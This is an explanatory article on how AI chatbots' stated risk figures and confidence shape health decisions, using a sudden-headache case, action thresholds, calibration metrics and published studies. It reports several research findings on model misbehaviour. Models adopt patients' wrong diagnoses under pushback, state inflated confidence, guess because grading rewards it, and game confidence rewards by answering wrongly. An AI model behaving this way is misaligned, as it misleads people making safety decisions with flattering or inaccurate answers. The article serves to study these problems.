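# How stated probabilities and risk estimates from AI systems affect people's safety decisions

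## Stated risks and the decisions that depend on them

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely some harm is. People now get such estimates from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT when they ask whether a symptom, a dose, a wild plant or a journey is dangerous. The answer often includes a percentage or a word like "rare". The reader then decides, for example, whether to see a doctor or take a second tablet. How well that decision turns out depends on how accurate the estimate was, what the reader took it to mean, and how much there was to lose.

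A person with a sudden, severe headache might ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital and read that the chance of a brain bleed is "under 1%". The bleed doctors worry about in this case is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain, typically from a leaking aneurysm (a weak, bulging stretch of artery). It is rare but often fatal. GPnotebook, a reference site for family doctors, puts one-year mortality at up to 65% without treatment and at 18% with prompt diagnosis and treatment. The person has to decide whether "under 1%" is low enough to stay at home.

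The case is invented, but a similar one arose in an experiment by Andrew Bean of Oxford University and his colleagues, in which volunteers took medical scenarios to chatbots. According to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, two volunteers described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go to an emergency department. The other left those words out, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying home. Nobody in the experiment was ill, so the episode is evidence about the advice people receive but not about what a frightened patient would do with it.

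### How many people ask

The newest independent survey of the habit is *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center questioned 3,488 US adults in June 2026. About a third (34%) said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is the headache patient's question. Nearly all of these users called the information at least somewhat helpful, though most had no way to check it.

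Other polls found similar rates. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives 32% for use within the past year. A West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025, described in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), found about one in four. The polls' questions differ, so the gap between their figures is poor evidence that use has grown. In a survey of nearly 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 29, covered in HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), more than 32% had asked a chatbot about drugs or drinking, and most of their questions concerned the risks. All these figures are self-reported.

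The only worldwide figures come from companies. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions as of July. The company's January figure was 230 million, which *Introducing ChatGPT Health* attributes to OpenAI's analysis of de-identified conversations. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that health care accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. These counts come from a company with a health product to promote, and they include questions about insurance and exercise plans as well as chest pain. Questions that affect someone's safety must be a small part of the total, but they still come from a lot of people.

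### Three kinds of statement

"Under 1%" in the headache case is an *event probability*, the chance that something will happen or is already happening in the world. If the chatbot adds "I am 95% confident in this answer", it is giving an *answer confidence*, its stated chance that its own answer is correct. A chatbot can also describe the chance of a bleed with a *verbal probability term*, such as "unlikely" or "rare", instead of a number. The reader then has to guess what number the word stands for.

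Tone can also convey a probability without any probability word. "This is a tension headache," for example, comes across as nearly certain. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* reports that researchers put health questions to five popular chatbots and judged about half of the answers problematic, although the chatbots often answered with confidence.

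Readers can easily confuse these kinds in a sentence, even though they are easy to distinguish in theory. Suppose the chatbot writes that it is "95% sure it is safe" to stay home. A reader could take this as an event probability, meaning a 95% chance of no bleed and a 5% chance of one. The sentence sounds reassuring, even though a 5% chance of a condition this deadly is frightening.

Another reader may remember the earlier "under 1%" and take the 95% as confidence in that figure. The danger would then be small if the chatbot is right, and the remaining 5% would be the chance that it has made a mistake, such as missing a detail. The patient needs an overall risk that combines the two. For example, if the chance of a bleed is 0.5% when the chatbot is right and 20% when it is wrong, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.5%. About two-thirds of that comes from the possibility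 of error, which the "under 1%" figure leaves out.

A third reader might take the figure to mean that 95% of the system's medical answers turn out to be correct. That would be weak evidence about this headache, since most medical questions are easier. "Safe" is also ambiguous. It can mean that there is no bleed, or that a bleed is too unlikely to justify the trip, and the second meaning already includes a judgement about what the trip is worth.

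Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that products commonly carry a brief notice that AI can make mistakes, while people use the same system for purposes with very different consequences. The same notice appears under a recipe and under a reply about a bleed, and it gives neither the probability of the bleed nor the probability that the answer is correct.

### When a probability is a good one

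One case can rarely show whether a stated probability was wrong. If the chatbot puts the risk of a bleed at 1% and the patient has one, the estimate may still have been right. Judging the chatbot's estimates takes many cases and two separate checks.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 20% of the days to which she gave a 20% chance. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to the cases in which the event occurs than to the others. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announced 20% every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

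Calibrated risk figures can still leave someone in danger. According to *Subarachnoid hemorrhage in the emergency department*, subarachnoid hemorrhage causes about 1% of all headaches seen in emergency departments. A chatbot that told every one of these headache patients that their risk was 1% would be calibrated across the group, but it would give the same figure to someone whose pain became severe within seconds as to someone with a hangover.

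The 1% depends on its *reference class*, the group of cases from which a probability is taken. A train's chance of running late is different over the whole year than on days of heavy snow. Both figures are correct, but a traveller in a blizzard needs the second. For the headache, the choice of class changes the answer by orders of magnitude. *Other primary headaches* gives about nine subarachnoid haemorrhages per 100,000 people a year in the general population. Among all headaches, the Danish Headache Society's *Reference programme (2020)* puts the severe causes together at far less than 1%, and the same passage tells doctors always to suspect a bleed when pain peaks within a few seconds.

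That instruction makes sense for a narrower group of patients. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* (Walton, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of alert adults who came to hospital with a severe headache that had peaked within an hour. Across the eight studies of one screening rule, an average of 5.0% had a bleed, ranging from 1.6% to 10%. *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department* (Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues) reviewed the records of 588 such patients at one Norwegian hospital and found a bleed in 9.9%.

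"Under 1%" is therefore a fair figure for headaches in general but probably too low for this one. This is uncertain because people who stay home and type a question may be at lower risk than the hospital patients, who had decided that their pain was worth a trip. But the only population-based data that *Other primary headaches* cites show 43 sudden-onset headaches per 100,000 adults a year, of which 38 had no underlying disease. That leaves roughly 12% with some other cause, though not always a bleed.

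The chatbot can pick the right class only if it has the right facts. In the Oxford scenario, the phrase that went with the better advice described how bad the pain was. But according to the same headache article, the diagnosis depends on how fast the pain comes on, not how bad it is. Patients have no particular reason to know this, or to mention how fast the pain came on unless asked.

### The action threshold

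To decide whether to take a precaution, the patient needs an *action threshold* as well as a calibrated probability from the right class. The threshold is the probability above which taking the precaution is better, on average, than going without it.

Let p be the chance of a bleed. Let C be the cost of the precaution, here a trip to the emergency department, with its bill and its hours in a waiting room. Let L be the loss if the bleed is real and the patient does nothing. Someone who goes pays C, bleed or no bleed. Someone who stays home loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. Going is the cheaper choice when C is smaller than p × L, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

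p > C/L

The idea entered medicine in a slightly more general form in a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* describes four outcomes (treated or untreated, with or without the disease), each with its own value, and defines the threshold as the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The headache rule is a special case. A person without a bleed who goes to hospital loses only the trip, so H = C. A person with a bleed avoids L but still makes the trip, so B = L − C. With these values, the expression reduces to C/L. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold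 beyond treatment to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is close to what the person at home is deciding.

Now some numbers. Count the trip as 1 unit of cost and an untreated bleed as 200. The threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%.

| Chance of a bleed | Average loss from staying home | Cost of going | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | Stay |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | No difference |
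| 0.9% | 1.8 | 1 | Go |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | Go |

The first three rows all fit the description "under 1%", but the patient should stay at some of these probabilities and leave at once at others. The chatbot's answer, even if it is true, is therefore not enough to decide whether to leave. Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how it compares with C/L, but the reader sees a small number and feels it can be ignored.

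The ratio of 200 was chosen for easy arithmetic, and many people would call it far too low for a condition that can kill. At 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and "under 0.1%" would not be enough to decide whether to go in either. The choice of ratio matters much less in the bottom row, where the chance of a bleed is 5%. Staying home is the better option there only for someone who thinks a missed bleed is less than 20 times as bad as a wasted evening in a waiting room.

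Doctors' thresholds for treatment vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* compares malaria with a suspicious spot on the lung. Because malaria kills quickly, clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain that the spot is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

The simple rule assumes, among other things, that the precaution prevents the whole loss, but hospital care does not save everyone with a bleed. If a precaution prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). GPnotebook's mortality figures, 65% at worst without treatment and 18% with it, would make e about 0.72, and the threshold in the example would rise modestly, from 0.5% to about 0.7%. The threshold rightly rises much more for a precaution that hardly helps.

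The rule also needs C and L on one scale, which is harder. Nobody can look up how many hours of waiting equal a death, so the person who will bear both has to supply the ratio. It differs between people for ordinary reasons such as money. In the West Health-Gallup survey, among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. If C is 4 units for such a person instead of 1, the threshold is 2%. Two people with the same headache and the same true probability can then reasonably choose differently. If a chatbot tells both of them "it is safe", that answer depends on a value of C/L that neither of them supplied or was told.

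Emergency medicine has in effect picked a very low threshold for investigating a possible brain bleed. The Ottawa SAH Rule, a checklist for alert patients with a new severe headache that peaks within an hour, calls for further investigation if any one of six features is present, including neck pain, an age of 40 or more, and a "thunderclap" onset. When Walton and colleagues pooled studies of the rule, it caught 99.5% of bleeds but also flagged about 76% of patients without one. They consider so many needless tests a real drawback. They also calculated that after a clear brain scan, done within six hours and read by a specialist, a patient still has a 0.15% chance of a bleed, so doctors would have to investigate about 658 more patients to find one. Further testing is not worthwhile if a missed bleed is judged 200 times as bad as a further test, but it is at 1,000 times as bad. Walton and colleagues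 do not choose a ratio, and they expect the decision to keep depending on how much risk the patient and physician will tolerate.

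## How a language model arrives at a probability

The "under 1%" in the headache case came from a program that writes its answer one piece at a time. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates numbers the same way it generates words. After "the chance of a bleed is under", the model might give the token "1" a probability of 60% and the token "5" a probability of 20%.

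The 60% here means that "1" is a likely continuation of the sentence, and it doesn't directly measure the chance of a bleed. The reliability of "under 1%" depends on how the model produced it. The model may have repeated a published rate, adjusted one to the user's details, computed the figure from data, or produced a plausible figure with no source. One answer can combine these methods, and the finished sentence looks the same whichever the model used.

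### Where the figure comes from

A model gets published rates from its training text, a web search or a document the user uploads. A rate that the model repeats can still come from the wrong reference class. For example, a model might give the 1% figure for all emergency-department headaches to someone whose pain peaked within seconds. The 5.0% from Walton and colleagues would be a better starting point for that person.

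A language model can also leave published rates out of its answer. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews gave ChatGPT an article for patients and a scientific paper about each of six medical procedures, and asked it to explain the risks as a doctor would. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and memory impairment in 14%. ChatGPT included none of the paper's percentages in its explanation, even when it had only the paper to work from. It wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak".

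When the request named the paper's file and allowed details from it, the answers included 94% of the items the researchers were looking for (percentages, extra side effects and research findings combined). GPT-5 behaved the same way. The test was small, covering six procedures, and a second person checked the scoring for only one of them. But the contrast was nearly all or nothing, so someone who wants the published figure should probably name the source and ask for the number.

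A published rate describes a group, and the user describes one person. To get from one to the other, a model has to adjust the rate. The correct method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a new detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the detail is among people who have the condition than among people who don't. Suppose the starting chance of a bleed is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and sudden onset is ten times as common in people with a bleed as in people without one. (The ten is invented for easy arithmetic.) Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. If the patient never mentions the sudden onset, the estimate stays at 1%.

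The opposite mistake is to count a detail twice. Because the 5.0% rate already applies to people whose headaches came on fast, multiplying its odds by ten for sudden onset would give about 34%, which is far too high. A chatbot may do neither calculation and just write a number that suits the description, so a figure introduced with "given your age and symptoms" may not have been adjusted for either.

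Many chatbots can also write and run code, which prevents most arithmetic errors. But a correct calculation can still give a different risk from the one the user needs. For example, hospital records may show that few patients with a certain symptom die, because doctors treated most of them. A formula fitted to those records gives the risk of dying with the usual care, but a person at home wants to know the risk of staying there.

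*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether models avoid this mistake. Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic were asked to write code that predicts outcomes from records in which past interventions had changed the results. In the healthcare task, the right quantity to predict was a patient's expected cost without enrolment in a care programme. When given no hint about the problem, the six older models wrote code for the right quantity in none of 180 responses, and the five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, did so in 3 of 150. In another 60 of those 150 responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not account for it.

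The newer models did much better on a task about job training, at 78%, perhaps because the dataset is famous among people who study this problem. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes, they succeeded in 448 of 450 responses across all the tasks, so they could evidently do the work once someone described the situation. An AI model did most of the scoring, but its verdicts on the code nearly always matched those of a human checker. The requests imitated those of data analysts, and a worried patient seems even less likely to supply that explanation.

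Finally, a model can give a figure that has no source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and his co-workers give a statistical explanation for why language models get some facts wrong. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it from other facts and can learn it only if it appears often enough in the training text. They prove that after the initial stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The side-effect rate of a rarely used drug may be similarly hard to learn, since perhaps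 only one study measured it, and perhaps no study has measured the rate for an unusual combination of drugs.

Guesses of this kind also tend to be too precise. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "September 30" when it could justify only "sometime in autumn". The equivalent in a medical answer is "2.3%" where the evidence supports "probably a few percent", and the decimal point makes readers think the figure came from counting cases.

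### Three ways to measure confidence in an answer

The three birthdays looked suspicious because they disagreed. Researchers use the same idea to measure confidence in an answer. They ask the model the same question many times, group the replies that mean the same thing, and count the replies in each group. If seven of ten replies call the headache a tension headache, the confidence in that answer is 70%.

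They can also read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, if the developer makes these available, or ask the model how sure it is. A person using a chat app normally sees only the confidence the model states, although anyone can repeat a question in a new conversation.

These methods measure different things. Repeated sampling shows how stable an answer is. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to produce that exact wording, so the probability is split between "tension headache" and "tension-type headache" even though they mean the same thing. A stated confidence is text that the model generates the same way it generates everything else. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts, and a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in every sample.

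Even a single stated confidence can leave out other values that the model gave substantial probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to include them. The model begins its confidence with "0.", and the method averages the ten digits that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and the digit 5 a probability of 40%, the average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.79, though the user would most likely see only 0.9.

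The gaps between the methods are large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found the same kind of gap across the field, and found stated confidence less reliable than token probability.

Other researchers have found stated confidence to be better calibrated than token probability, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how both results can arise. They kept the answers and stated confidence from five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations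 of model and question set, this change reversed which method looked better calibrated. A token probability therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what text came before the answer.

Stated confidence has a different weakness in that it hardly varies. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 confidence scores from five small models on factual and mathematical questions, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on each question: one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for passing. A model with a chance p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive when p is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore answer, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions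 where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

So either the 90 or the pass was a misleading sign of how likely the answer was to be right. Ghosh and colleagues also found that agreement among repeated answers was better than the percentages at separating right answers from wrong ones, and that the two measures had almost no correlation. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, so the same test on a leading chatbot could turn out differently.

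### What training does to stated confidence

A model's first stage of training teaches it to predict text, which encourages calibration in the probabilities it gives to that text. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the text that came next. If the model gave a group of answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training tends to make such improvements. Kalai and his co-workers reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after this first stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards some answers over others. The charts concern token probabilities, so they don't show that GPT-4 could accurately state its confidence in words.

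Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but calibration got worse in every model. They also showed each assistant the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as something the user had written. Its confidence was between 16 and 27 points higher on average when the answer was presented as its own, depending on how they measured it. A user could apply this by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. Presenting answers as the user's reduced overconfidence on exam questions, but the experiment didn't test users who hoped for a particular answer.

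Training on human preferences may be part of the cause. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the quality of the answer. Training with such a reward model therefore encourages the language model to sound confident.

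Kalai and his co-workers blame grading. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right then earns p points on average, which is never less than zero, so the best strategy is to guess every time. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

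As a remedy, they propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A correct answer still earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. As with the action threshold for the trip to hospital, how bad it is to be wrong determines how sure one has to be. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

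The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of a current chatbot's overconfidence comes from grading and how much from preference training. It also covers only whether a model answers or abstains. A test that ignores stated confidence doesn't reward a model for inflating the figure or for getting it right.

Other researchers reward the accuracy of the stated probability directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a point for a correct answer with a penalty equal to the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is smallest, at p(1 − p), when the model states p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing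 the answer most likely to be correct.

If the penalty counted three times as much, a model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.3 − 0.63, or −0.33, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can game some confidence rewards in practice, and works out conditions under which a reward favours both accuracy and calibration.

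This kind of training needs questions with known answers. It can teach a model to estimate how likely it is to be right about a date or a sum. Training it to give an estimate like "under 1%" for a headache would require data on how a great many headaches turned out.

### How the question moves the answer

The way a risk is worded can change the advice a language model gives. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called FrameBench-HPS, which contains 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each decision appears with several probabilities of success and in different wordings, such as a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

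Switching between the gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of the groups. Nearly all of these changes (98.1%) were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of groups switched directly between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of groups, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

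The low reversal rate is only partly reassuring, because "uncertain" and "no" are different advice to a person deciding whether to have an operation. Human raters who didn't know which wording had produced each response also judged that responses to the loss wording presented slightly more risk, at 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale. They were rating text, so the result doesn't show what a patient would do.

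Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with three models and 32 conversationally worded decisions, Zhang and colleagues asked each question three times. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical wordings and 34.3% of comparisons between opposite wordings.

The same test included two remedies. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording cut the changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Restating the probability in a standard form that gave both sides, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of no success, cut them to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Users can restate probabilities this way without any special software. Doing so makes the advice more consistent, but consistent advice can still be wrong, and most of the scenarios had no correct answer to compare it with.

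FrameBench-HPS supplied the probability in the question, so it tested only how models get from a probability to a recommendation. The chances of success ranged from 20% to 80%. The wording shifted the models' risk ratings about five times as much at 20% as at 80%, so the effect may be even smaller for a headache with a 99% chance of being harmless. In ordinary use, a chatbot often writes the figure itself and then bases its advice on it. Whether it writes "99% are harmless" or "1% are dangerous" might affect what it writes next, but the experiment didn't test this.

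The form of answer that the user requests can also affect how much certainty a model expresses. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles with too little information to solve. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the only clue is that it isn't in the white one. The model should have expressed doubt when asked whether the pencil was in the blue box. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as certain.

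Zhang and Coston found a different effect of format in a follow-up to their coding experiment. They asked six models to rate their confidence that the code they had just written dealt with the effect of past interventions. One version of the question asked for a percentage and the other for a category from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Both allowed "N/A" for code that didn't attempt to deal with the effect. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered "N/A" to the percentage question but chose a confidence category for the same code, while the reverse happened in four cases.

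"N/A" and "somewhat confident" can't both describe the same piece of code. Zhang and Coston don't attribute the difference to numbers alone, because the two questions were also worded differently. But a user who saw only one answer would have had no sign that the model could also give the other.

### What the user hopes to hear

Someone with a bad headache usually hopes it is nothing serious, and may type "it's probably just stress, right?" Others are convinced that they are dying. These hopes and fears can change the model's reply, even though they don't change the chance of a brain bleed. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*.

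In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. Another AI model played the patient, who insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. One type of patient was anxious and cited things read online, while another feared a serious diagnosis and argued for a more acceptable one. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and to have been dismissed by doctors for a long time.

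The two consumer models in the test were less likely to adopt a patient's wrong belief. When the belief was wrong but close to the truth, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, often to something the patient hadn't proposed. Patients who only expressed doubt also shifted the models' answers more than most patients who named a disease. Much of the effect seems to come from pushback itself, so an innocent "are you sure?" may be enough to change an answer.

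There is a related risk in pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation as one's own opinion. Sanz-Guerrero and his colleagues found that a model may examine a user's claim more critically than its own. It may still give way once the user starts to defend the claim.

Sycophancy also affects how models report the published rates from which an estimate should start. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured sycophancy by topic and found that models gave in to users on 16.6% of trials about how common diseases are and who is at risk. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the rate only from 20.2% to 13.7%. Models also gave in more to users who presented themselves as doctors than to laypeople.

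These results all concern diagnoses and facts. A hopeful user can probably also lower the percentage a model gives, but the results don't show by how much. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that could measure this. It compares, in log odds, the probabilities a model gives when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the user's own. Log odds suit rare dangers because they treat a fall from 1% to 0.5% as about as large as a fall from 10% to 5%. With the 0.5% threshold from the headache example, a shift from 0.9% to 0.4% would be enough to change "go to hospital" to "stay home".

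## How well the stated probabilities match what happens

It takes many cases to show whether 0.9% or 0.4% was the better figure for the headache. Researchers have fairly often compared a model's stated confidence in its answers with outcomes, but they have much less often done so for its stated probability of an event such as a bleed.

### How to score a probability

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are correct. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is a weighted average of gaps like this one. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

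ECE = sum over all bins of (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. For event probabilities, the share of cases in which the event occurred replaces accuracy.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its stated probabilities aren't useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can get an ECE near zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, like a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 20% of days. The ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the probabilities into bins.

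The *Brier score*, the squared gap that served above as a training penalty, needs no bins. Researchers average it over all cases, with p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the answer was correct or the event occurred, otherwise 0):

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over all cases of (p − y)²

In the first example, the score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. If the model had stated 70%, it would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap. In general, if the true probability is r and the system states s, the expected score is:

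r(1 − r) + (s − r)²

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The first depends only on how common the event is, so raw Brier scores are hard to compare between groups with different outcome rates. If 1% of a group have a bleed, a system that tells everyone the risk is zero scores 0.01, which looks far better than the 0.25 for a correct forecast of 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore interprets Brier scores alongside base rates, and separates calibration from how well the forecasts distinguish groups with different outcome rates.

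The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random case in which the event occurred received a higher probability than a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so dividing every risk by ten wouldn't change it.

### Confidence in medical and factual answers

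Developers rarely publish calibration scores with new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports gave results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration. Most current figures therefore come from outside researchers, who usually test models that are a few months old.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

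| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The best models were off by about six percentage points on average, and part of that gap is probably chance, because the figures are averages over specialties with only 100 questions each. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 90% for 100 answers, the number correct would typically differ from 90 by two or three, giving an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to mean anything. It is also somewhat unclear what the ratings measure. Boie and colleagues treated a score of 80 as a probability of 80%, but the request for ratings never mentioned the chance of being right.

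The average also hides large differences between subjects. ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so the subject may not be the cause of these differences.

The newest general test covers 15 models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so no model could have seen them in training. Some questions required arithmetic or picturing a physical scene. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that its answer was correct.

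Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that always claimed to be certain and was wrong on 36.7% of the questions.

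One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right to Gemini's 82.7%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as the probability for every answer, the volunteer would have scored about 0.208 and Gemini about 0.143. The volunteer improved on that baseline by much more than Gemini did, and so was evidently better at telling which answers were wrong. However, this was only one person, and the questions weren't about health or safety.

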